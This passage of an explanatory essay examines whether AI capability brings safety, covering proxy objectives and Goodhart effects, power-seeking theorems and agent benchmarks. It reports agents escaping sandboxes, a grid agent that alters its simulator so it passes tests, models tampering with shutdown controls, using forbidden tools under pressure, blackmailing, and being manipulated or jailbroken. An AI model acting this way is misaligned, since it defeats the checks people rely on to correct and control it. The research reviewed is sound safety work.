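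When asked how to make human-level AI safe, LeCun answers that it doesn't exist yet. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, and turbojets later became extremely reliable. This is a fair reason not to demand a complete solution in advance. But engineers learned part of what they know about jet safety from crashes, so the comparison works only if people survive the early failures of AI, as accelerationists assume they will.

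LeCun applied the same reasoning to the break-ins by AI agents during 2026. As Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called them "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right, the incidents are not evidence that intelligent systems develop malicious aims. But they weaken his forecast that developers will build effective safeguards, because OpenAI's agents got out even though the company had skilled staff, plenty of money and strong commercial reasons to build a secure sandbox.

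### Goertzel's case against lethality by default

The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel also rejects the idea that superintelligence would normally be lethal, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two days after Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, Goertzel (2026) described their thesis as "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

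Goertzel bases his view of evil on a theory of how minds work. In this theory, every mind has to balance a drive to preserve its boundaries and identity with a drive to go beyond what it has been. Evil arises when either drive becomes excessive. Too much self-protection confines a mind within its boundaries, and too much self-transformation leads to grandiosity. The usual cause of imbalance is a struggle with other systems over limited resources. Evil is therefore a condition that a person, a company or an AI can fall into, and superintelligence is not inherently evil.

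If Goertzel is right, the outcome depends heavily on the conditions in which AI develops. He agrees that the risks are real and that developers are not taking enough care, though he thinks the warnings are mixed with self-interest and elitism. His theory also gives a reason to worry about unconstrained development, because companies racing for chips and customers are struggling over limited resources.

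The theory is less helpful against the danger Bostrom describes, which doesn't require evil in Goertzel's sense. A paperclip maker could harm people out of indifference, without being grandiose or feeling threatened. Goertzel would need to show that a balanced mind also cares about others, or that minds without this balance can't become very capable. The theory also includes no way to measure the balance, so a developer couldn't use it to check a particular system.

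### Are intelligent people a good guide?

People are the only example of general intelligence with a long record, and some evidence from them is encouraging. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, the economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted volunteers into groups by their scores on an intelligence test. The volunteers played games for money, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by cheating, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. The groups cooperated about equally at first. Over time, cooperation became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

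The difference disappeared when the game was less likely to continue for another round. A simplified version helps explain why. Suppose two players earn $3 each per round if both cooperate and $1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns $5 and the other earns nothing. One player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

| Chance of another round | Expected earnings from always cooperating | Expected earnings from always cheating |
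|---|---|---|
| 75% | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| 25% | $4.00 | $5.33 |

Players benefit from cooperating when the game is likely to continue, and more intelligent players may be better at seeing this. If so, their cooperation is evidence that intelligence helps people understand their own interests, but much weaker evidence that it makes them kinder. An AI that depended on people and expected to deal with them again would have a similar reason to cooperate, but an AI powerful enough to ignore retaliation would not.

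Some people behave well even when nobody can punish them, but their motives for doing so evolved under particular conditions. Goertzel, following the biologist E. O. Wilson, traces human selfishness to competition between individuals and self-sacrifice to competition between groups. Training an AI doesn't automatically reproduce either kind of competition. As its other route to natural alignment, *Against Coercion* suggests that an AI might adopt the values that evolved in humans as part of its own view of the world, but an AI can learn what people value without adopting those values.

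Bostrom warns that all human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist. Even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have brains that are nearly identical in structure. A pattern found among people, such as more cooperation at higher intelligence, may therefore not hold for a machine with a different structure and history. Bostrom writes that even an intelligent alien from a social species might resent free-riders or care about its reputation, while an artificial mind need not care about such things.

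Models trained on human writing may be more like people than the machines Bostrom had in mind in 2012. That is only partly reassuring, since Bengio and his co-authors fear that such models also pick up human drives like self-preservation. If AI turns out to be very unlike people, it may lack the human urge to dominate, as LeCun expects, but it may also lack human sympathy. It could still seek power if power helped it reach another goal.

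## Why might competence make a slightly wrong aim more dangerous?

Developers usually can't train AI directly on what people want, so they train it on a measurable target, such as the ratings people give its answers. This target, called a proxy objective, is nearly always a little wrong. A more competent system is better at finding cases where the target differs from what people want, so the same small error can do more harm.

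### Selecting on a proxy

Suppose a developer generates many answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true value plus an unrelated error. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and about 95% of its values between −2 and 2. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

expected true value at a score of x = x/2

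The best of 10 answers scores about 2.2 on average, and its true value is about 1.1. The best of a million scores about 6.9, and its true value is about 3.4. In both cases the score is about twice the true value, but the larger search still finds a better answer.

This changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In the last column below, the error follows one such distribution, a Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

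| Score | Expected true value with a normal error | Expected true value with a heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an answer that scores 100 almost certainly got its score from an enormous error, because a true value near 100 is practically impossible. Beyond a score of about 4, the expected true value falls towards the average as the score rises.

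*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It also shows that a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving far from its starting point during training, can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can get a huge average score by very occasionally giving an answer whose score is inflated by an enormous error, while otherwise behaving almost exactly as before.

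An average answer is disappointing but not disastrous. Selecting for a high score does harm only if the things that inflate the score also reduce the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a case in which the size of the errors depends on the true value, and pushing the score ever higher does unlimited harm.

To see whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models, but the researchers warn that future ones may differ. They also doubt that error and true value are independent, as some of their theorems require. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They found that dependence makes no essential difference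 when error and true value are both light-tailed, but that a heavy-tailed error can still make further optimisation harmful.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system could agree with people about almost every outcome and still choose the worst one. In its example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People most want both trains to go straight. They mind somewhat if one train turns, and if both turn, the trains crash. The AI values three of the four settings exactly as people do but rates the crash highest, so it causes the crash.

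Twenty switches would have about a million settings, and a single overrated one could be enough. A developer who tested a random sample would probably never see the disagreement. Cross and colleagues prove that such value functions can pass very strict tests, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce one.

One proposed safeguard is to limit how hard a system optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best-rated options, such as the top 1%. If one of a million possible settings would crash the trains but is mistakenly rated the best, a system that always takes the top-rated setting will crash them every time. A quantilizer would choose among about 10,000 settings and crash them about once in 10,000 attempts, but it would usually miss the best setting.

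### Why different aims favour the same means

A system could also do harm in the course of getting what it needs to pursue its aim. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual examples:

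- **Continued operation.** A system that someone has switched off can't work towards anything.
- **An unchanged final goal.** This is why Häggström's paperclip maker would nearly always keep its present goal.
- **Resources.** Money, energy and computing power are useful for most projects.
- **Information and ability.** A system that knows more and thinks better can choose better plans.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot needs to survive only until it delivers the coffee. An AI with a broad, long-term aim would have reason to protect itself for much longer and to gather far more resources.

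The orthogonality thesis leaves open what a superintelligence would want. Instrumental convergence suggests that we could still predict some of its behaviour, and that competence would make that behaviour more dangerous. A strong system with a reason to avoid being switched off might succeed where a weak one could do little.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to what an agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he separates three claims:

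1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential catastrophe needs the last claim, while its defenders mostly support the first. The first can be true without the last, just as most people want some money but very few try to rule the world.

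### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and study an ideal agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. For any set of rewards, they consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. Under fairly general conditions, at least as many arrangements favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

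Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or enter a room from which it can reach any of nine others. It will go wherever the reward is highest. If someone assigns ten different rewards to the ten states at random, shutting down is best in only one case out of ten. In this sense, staying on is the better choice for most goals.

Thorstad replies by changing how shutdown works, so that an agent that shuts down enters a "Dreamland" of 91 harmless states, where it can do things like count sheep but can never leave. Shuffling 100 rewards among all the states puts the highest one in Dreamland 91% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to spend eternity counting sheep. If a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, counting states is also a poor way to predict whether it would resist an ordinary shutdown.

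The theorem is also about shuffled rewards, and nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling. If you shuffled the values of a person who helps an old lady across the street, most of the results would favour robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became a criminal. Similarly, an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to control humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their agents would gather resources at others' expense.

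Later results removed some of the restrictions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many decision-makers that are far from optimal also have this tendency, provided that someone can redirect them towards different targets. Tarsney proved that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pick an option that lets it do everything the alternative would, and more. If the option expands what the agent can bring about in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to get it.

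Real choices are seldom like that, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such an agent could expect to achieve nearly anything it wanted with that power, so we would need to know less about its aims to predict that it would take the chance. The theorems are therefore more informative about the systems that worry people most than about today's AI.

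### *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most direct mathematical argument that competence turns a slightly wrong aim into a disaster. In its model, a designer has preferences about outcomes but can't write them down fully, so the designer gives an agent a proxy objective. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the plan that scores highest on the proxy. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning that the score depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

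Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. Its score is excellent, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

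An incompetent agent would probably not have caused this damage. If it had changed code at random, the utility company would have rejected the changes. The danger comes from an agent that understands the grid well enough to find what its designer forgot to forbid. After discovering the problem, the designer can forbid changes to the thresholds, but can't list every other loophole in advance.

#### What counts as a catastrophe

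The definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy is a way of acting that reflects no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the best result such a policy can achieve the "contemporary value", because it roughly matches how things stand before anyone uses the AI.

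An uninformed reward is an arbitrary objective that reflects nothing the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that pursued one would rearrange the world to suit it, possibly beyond recognition. Nearly all possible arrangements of the world are worthless to people, so the expected value of the result is close to zero.

A catastrophe here is any result worth less than a safety threshold, which lies between the value of leaving the AI unused and the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If those values are 0.6 and 0.01, the threshold might be 0.5. The term therefore covers a wide range of results, including some much less bad than human extinction.

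#### How much the designer would have to explain

Marklund and colleagues then ask how much the proxy must reveal about the designer's preferences to keep the agent above the threshold. Under their assumptions:

bits of information needed ≥ D / p

Here D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. It grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The quantity p is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried.

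The division by p reflects a need for backup plans, because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a million is possible, the designer has to identify about a million safe ones to expect that the agent can achieve one of them.

For a coding agent, a single outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. The designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Suppose identifying one safe outcome takes a terabyte, the threshold is 0.5 and one outcome in a million is possible. The proxy would then have to contain about 500,000 terabytes of information about what the designer wants.

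That number depends almost entirely on guesses. With the values above (0.5 for the threshold and 0.01 for an arbitrary objective), D is only about 2.3 bits. Even if only one outcome in a billion were possible, the formula would require only about 290 megabytes. It gives an impossible amount only if one assumes that an arbitrary objective is worth extremely close to zero. The formula also gives a minimum, so the real requirement could be higher. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

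The theorem also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. In reality, an agent that learns people hate one blackout can infer that they would hate the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that this may not help much, because if one outcome in a group is impossible, the similar ones probably are too. But some human preferences apply across very different outcomes. People object to mass death however it happens, and an agent that had learned this could rule out a vast number of plans at once.

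#### The right amount of capability

The last result concerns limits on capability, which the model represents by keeping the agent's behaviour close to harmless, uninformed behaviour. However little information the proxy gives about the designer's wishes, there is some proxy and some limit that make using the agent better than not using it. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law", under which too little capability achieves nothing, too much leads to catastrophe, and the right amount is useful.

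This is encouraging for people who want a ceiling on capability, because it suggests that developers could stop below the dangerous level and still get some of the benefits. But the result shows only that a suitable limit exists, not how to find it or how large the benefit would be. A developer who raised capability step by step might see better results each time until the system passed the peak, so a good record with weaker models would be poor evidence about the next one.

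### Revising the objective and judging actions

Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world. If people can revise the objective during use, they don't have to anticipate everything. A grid engineer could see that the agent had loosened a threshold, restore the old setting and correct the objective before any blackout. The agent could also ask before making an unusual change, or learn from its surroundings what the engineers care about. Marklund and colleagues think these approaches should work better than a fixed objective, but leave open when they would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

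Revising a flawed aim works only if people notice the problem while they can still reverse it. In the grid example, the agent has altered the simulator that would have revealed the danger. A sufficiently capable agent with a fixed idea of success might also resist revision, since instrumental convergence predicts that it will try to keep its goal as a means of achieving it. Revision therefore works best when the agent accepts correction for reasons other than its score.

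A designer can also judge the agent's actions directly. An objective might reward the agent for acting as a careful engineer would, or penalise it for changing a safety threshold without an engineer's approval. The theorem doesn't cover such objectives, because they depend on how the agent gets its result as well as on the result itself.

Judging each step is safer but harder, because it requires someone, or something, able to tell a good step from a bad one. A designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. An AI that only imitated people would also have trouble discovering what people don't know how to do. Developers who want superhuman results therefore have a reason to judge outcomes, and the most valuable uses of AI may be the ones where judging actions is hardest. Developers could mix the two approaches, for example by letting an agent search freely for cures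 but not experiment on patients without permission. The safety of such a mix would depend on whether the rules covered the harmful shortcuts.

### Are trained systems such optimisers?

The agent in the theorem knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the plan with the highest score. Critics answer that nobody builds AI like that. Training uses rewards to shape a model's behaviour, without necessarily making the reward the model's goal. Developers also usually release the model in a fixed form after training, and it may have learned a collection of habits instead of a single aim. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an outcome when people use it, but they leave to later research whether it might still behave as if it did.

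Thorstad adds that language models understand more than the literal instruction. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. The model refused and explained that the aim was to save lives. This is good evidence that a model can fill in what a badly worded request leaves out. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do after long training on a flawed score, because a model can know what people want without pursuing it.

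Tests of current models find a little of the predicted behaviour. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a training run was about to be shut down to cut costs, and the model had to save it. It could export the results or request an extension, or it could tamper with the shutdown controls.

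The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official route could not succeed, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the idea that systems break rules when doing so helps with the task, although the researchers caution that the behaviour need not reflect strategic planning. The 5.1% overall rate also shows that these models usually did not put the task above everything else.

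In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether more training towards a target makes things worse. They gave the same 76 prompts to successive versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, as its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers. Another model judged whether each reply showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, such as planning to evade shutdown. The share of replies that did rose from 25.0% before preference training, the previous stage, to 46.1% early in this one, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

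So harder training towards a target doesn't always produce more of this reasoning. But the test measured what the model wrote, not what it did, and two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the replies at the peak. Results from a small model are also weak evidence about the extremely capable agent in the theorem. If stronger models' failures are mostly incoherent mistakes, the theorem will be a poor guide to them, but the known cases of models gaming their targets suggest it has some relevance.

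### When cooperation serves an AI better

A highly capable AI with a wrong aim might still find it easier to cooperate with people than to fight them. Humans could exterminate honeybees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Rival companies also tend to look for new customers instead of destroying each other. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, points out that disempowering humanity might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

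Suppose an AI can get 60% of what it wants by trading with people. A takeover would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so trade is the better choice unless the takeover has more than a 60% chance of success. If the AI's aim is modest and trade gets it 95% of what it wants, the takeover needs more than a 95% chance.

Greater capability could shift this balance toward conflict, because an AI's chance of winning could approach 100% while people might have less and less to offer it. Some critics argue that the balance shouldn't change, because greater capability makes cooperation easier as well as conflict. A more capable AI could indeed gain more from trade, for example by inventing new sources of energy instead of seizing existing ones.

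Cooperation also doesn't prevent harm from indifference. People have wiped out many rainforest species by clearing land, without any hostility toward them. The grid agent isn't hostile to anyone either. It works for the utility company throughout, but the blackout becomes more likely because its objective doesn't include that risk.

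## Do more capable models score as safer in tests?

Tests can help show how actual models behave, which arguments about ideal optimisers can't settle. In a typical study, researchers give each of a dozen or more models a capability score and a safety score, then calculate how closely the two are related. Most use a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by capability with their order by safety. It is +1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if a model's place in one doesn't help predict its place in the other. Unless noted otherwise, a higher safety score below means a safer model, so a positive correlation favours the view that intelligence and safety rise together.

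### What *Safetywashing* measured

Ren, Basart and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted sum of results that varied most from model to model. This sum, called the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation, so a single number describes a model's general capability fairly well.

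They then ranked the same models on tests that other researchers had published as measures of safety. Capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so a safety test that correlates this strongly with capability may mostly measure capability.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
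| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
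| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

An optimist can still count higher scores as progress on safety, because a model that repeats fewer medical myths misleads fewer people, even if it improved only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues partly agree. If a test measures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, they expect later models to improve on it without dedicated safety work, so they think safety researchers should work on something else. But they deny that these improvements lower overall risk, because the same models also know more about weapons.

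The tests at the top and bottom of the table also differ in what they measure. ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, while the sycophancy test looks at what it does when a user has already stated an opinion. More capable models did better on the first and worse on the second. Häggström's Go program illustrates this gap between knowledge and conduct, since it could recognise a moral rule and still ignore it. Ren and colleagues also suggest this distinction, but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation for each test, because plausible arguments had often predicted it wrongly.

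The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, takes the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and averages it. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while a strong model is right 90% of the time but always states 99%:

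- Weak model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- Strong model: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.10

A lower Brier score is better, so the overconfident strong model ranks above the perfectly calibrated weak one. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

### Choosing a forbidden tool

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier and mostly answered questions, while later tests let models act. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 979 simulated work situations involving cybersecurity, dangerous biology and chemistry, or an AI's attempts to copy and protect itself. In each, the model could finish its task with a safe tool or with a forbidden tool whose harmful consequences the instructions spelled out. The safe tool always returned an error. Up to 12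 messages then put growing pressure on the model, for example by moving a deadline closer or threatening to replace the model.

Before any pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of cases on average. By the end of the messages, the average was 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ignorance of the rule does not explain the failures, because in more than 99% of cases the models answered "no" when asked directly whether they were allowed to use the tool.

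Capability explained very little of the difference in conduct between models, with a correlation of about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, since its text links capability to safety and a figure caption links it to misuse. With only 12 models, a result of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6, so the direction hardly matters. Sehwag and colleagues took their capability scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had classed the same website as a test of alignment, which shows that researchers use both words loosely.

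### A correlation that faded

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), a study of agent tests, shows how easily results from a small group of models can mislead. It measured capability with two exams, one covering many school and university subjects and the other graduate-level science. It also put each model through 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Mistral-Large did so 85% of the time and o3-mini 1%.

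Among the first 21 models, capability correlated at −0.45 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Wang and colleagues then added 19 models. The correlation was +0.07 among the new models and −0.16 across all 40. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups' correlations ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so they can't be sure that the relation differs between the groups. Still, the evidence that more capable models behave worse looks much weaker than it did.

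Earlier in the same project, they had seen a result disappear when they tested more models. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless seemed to carry out more harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many published claims about capability and safety are based on groups not much larger than seven models.

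Differences between companies were more noticeable. Six developers had at least four models in the study, and among a single developer's models the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.26 for refusing harmful requests despite a jailbreak. After adjusting for capability, which developer made the model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in rank on the first measure and more than half on the second. This fits the view that safety depends on what developers do, though each company contributed only a few models and the exams may have missed some skills that agents need.

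Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Models' scores in the exam on many subjects had a correlation of 0.76 with the headline score, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records they labelled correctly. Depending on which measure they chose, a researcher could use the same models and records to argue that capability brings safety or that it makes almost no difference.

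### Advice that people can safely follow

*HearsayBench* covers harm that can occur without a malicious user or a disobedient model. For the benchmark, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people who have fewer options than they say, such as refugees without papers or workers who can't leave their employer. In one, a North Korean teenager asks about a suspicious device they found. Several models recommended telling the local authorities, which could be very dangerous for the teenager.

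Another AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. No model averaged more than 3.08 for safety, although the highest averages were 4.41 for understanding the person's situation and 4.76 for tone. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't follow capability. They define capability as whether the person could do what the model suggested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on that measure, but 0.09 points lower for safety.

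The paper's own results suggest a closer connection across the whole group. The published averages give a correlation of about 0.95 between the models' overall score and the safety of their advice, or about 0.70 without the four weakest models. The overall score combines understanding, practicality, tone and honesty, but not harm. Some of the correlation may come from the AI judge, which produced both scores from the same answers. The judge was also one of the 15 models it scored, although its verdicts agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned.

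Both findings can be true, because a model that badly misunderstands a situation will probably give dangerous advice, so the weakest models score lowest. Among the better models, further gains in capability improve safety much less. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol gave clearly safer advice than GPT-5.5 (3.08 against 2.59), but most of the gain concerned physical harm. The model improved less at foreseeing punishment by a family, employer or community. Its warm tone could also make its remaining mistakes more persuasive.

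### Why two agent tests disagree

Two other studies of agents seem to contradict each other. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models planned more safely, while *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate into harmful behavior.

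Chen and colleagues gave 13 models 570 long computer tasks, some with careless users and others with users trying to trick the agent. In one task, the agent must buy theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time", but nobody has said who the product leads are and several cards are on file. A safe agent asks who the tickets are for and which card to use. To pass, an agent has to avoid every unsafe step, not just reach an acceptable result.

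Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, acted safely in 3% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 79%. Safety generally rose with a model's ability to follow instructions, and newer versions from the same company usually did better. Google's Gemini improved from 17% with 2.5 Pro to 61% with 3 Pro. The gains were uneven, however. Claude 4.5 Sonnet handled 96% of the malicious requests safely, but when a harmless user left out important details, it avoided a risky guess only 6% of the time.

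Nöther and colleagues built teams of agents for jobs such as planning travel and writing software. They secretly told one agent to manipulate the others into a harmful action, such as deleting a user's files. They gave each agent this role in turn and measured how often at least one attack on a given target succeeded. The rate rose from 68% for Llama 8B to 82% for Llama 70B, and from 62% for GPT-4o-mini to 76% for GPT-4.1.

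The studies differ in what counts as safe. In the second study, a weak agent could count as safe because it tried to delete the files and failed, or because it never understood the manipulator. Chen and colleagues leave out runs that broke down for technical reasons before anything unsafe happened, so a weak model gets less credit for incompetence. They also count a sensible question or refusal as a success, and recognising when to ask takes some ability.

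Every agent in a team in the second study ran on the same model, so Llama 70B faced a more skilful manipulator than Llama 8B did. The same paper also tested a simpler attack, in which the researchers appended a fixed command to the user's request. This attack succeeded 52% of the time against Llama 8B and 64% against Llama 70B. The gap is nearly as large as before, so better attackers explain little of it. The larger model probably also carried out harmful instructions more competently.

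### The same two models in five benchmarks

All these benchmarks tested Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Comparing only these two removes differences between companies but leaves only one pair of models. The table includes two more tests that Wang and colleagues ran. InjecAgent hides hostile instructions in the information an agent's tools return, and AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. Here a lower number means a safer model.

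| Test | What the percentage measures | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench, no pressure | Cases where it used the forbidden tool | 38% | 12% |
| PropensityBench, with pressure | Cases where it used the forbidden tool | 67% | 55% |
| LPS-Bench | Tasks with at least one unsafe step | 97% | 95% |
| InjecAgent | Hidden instructions it obeyed | 68% | 65% |
| Nöther and colleagues, fixed command | Harmful actions the attack achieved | 52% | 64% |
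| Nöther and colleagues, hostile agent | Harmful actions the attack achieved | 68% | 82% |
| AgentHarm | Average share of a harmful task completed | 11% | 22% |

Larger models are clearly safer in tests of whether they follow a stated rule and avoid a harmful shortcut, but clearly less safe in tests where doing harm takes some skill. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks skill. Llama 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, ahead of far more capable ones, but this doesn't show that it is the least willing to do harm.

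Incompetence limits the harm a model can do, so someone choosing a model today can reasonably count it as safety. But this protection goes away as models improve. A developer that wants to know whether the next model will be safe needs to separate cases where a model tried to do something harmful and failed from cases where it didn't try.

### Does reasoning help?

The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, is mixed. In the study by Nöther and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3 was the hardest to manipulate overall, with attacks succeeding 40% of the time. They succeeded only 13% of the time when its agents debated a question with each other, but 95% of the time in travel planning, the highest rate of any model on that task.

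PropensityBench shows a similar spread. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini used the forbidden tool much less often than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which used it in 46% of cases under pressure. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before acting, had the worst result. Reasoning can help a model justify a risky action as well as notice the risk. The models' most common justification for using the tool was that the task required it.

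These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, maker and safety training. A fairer experiment would give one model the same tasks, changing only whether its reasoning is switched on.

### Changing safety while capability stays the same

Some experiments hold the model fixed and show that its safety can still change a great deal. Sehwag and colleagues gave forbidden tools harmless-sounding names. In one case, they replaced a name beginning "force privilege escalation" with one about enabling "direct log access mode". The tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same, but o4-mini's use of forbidden tools rose from 16% to 59% of cases, so its good behaviour had evidently depended in part on the alarming names.

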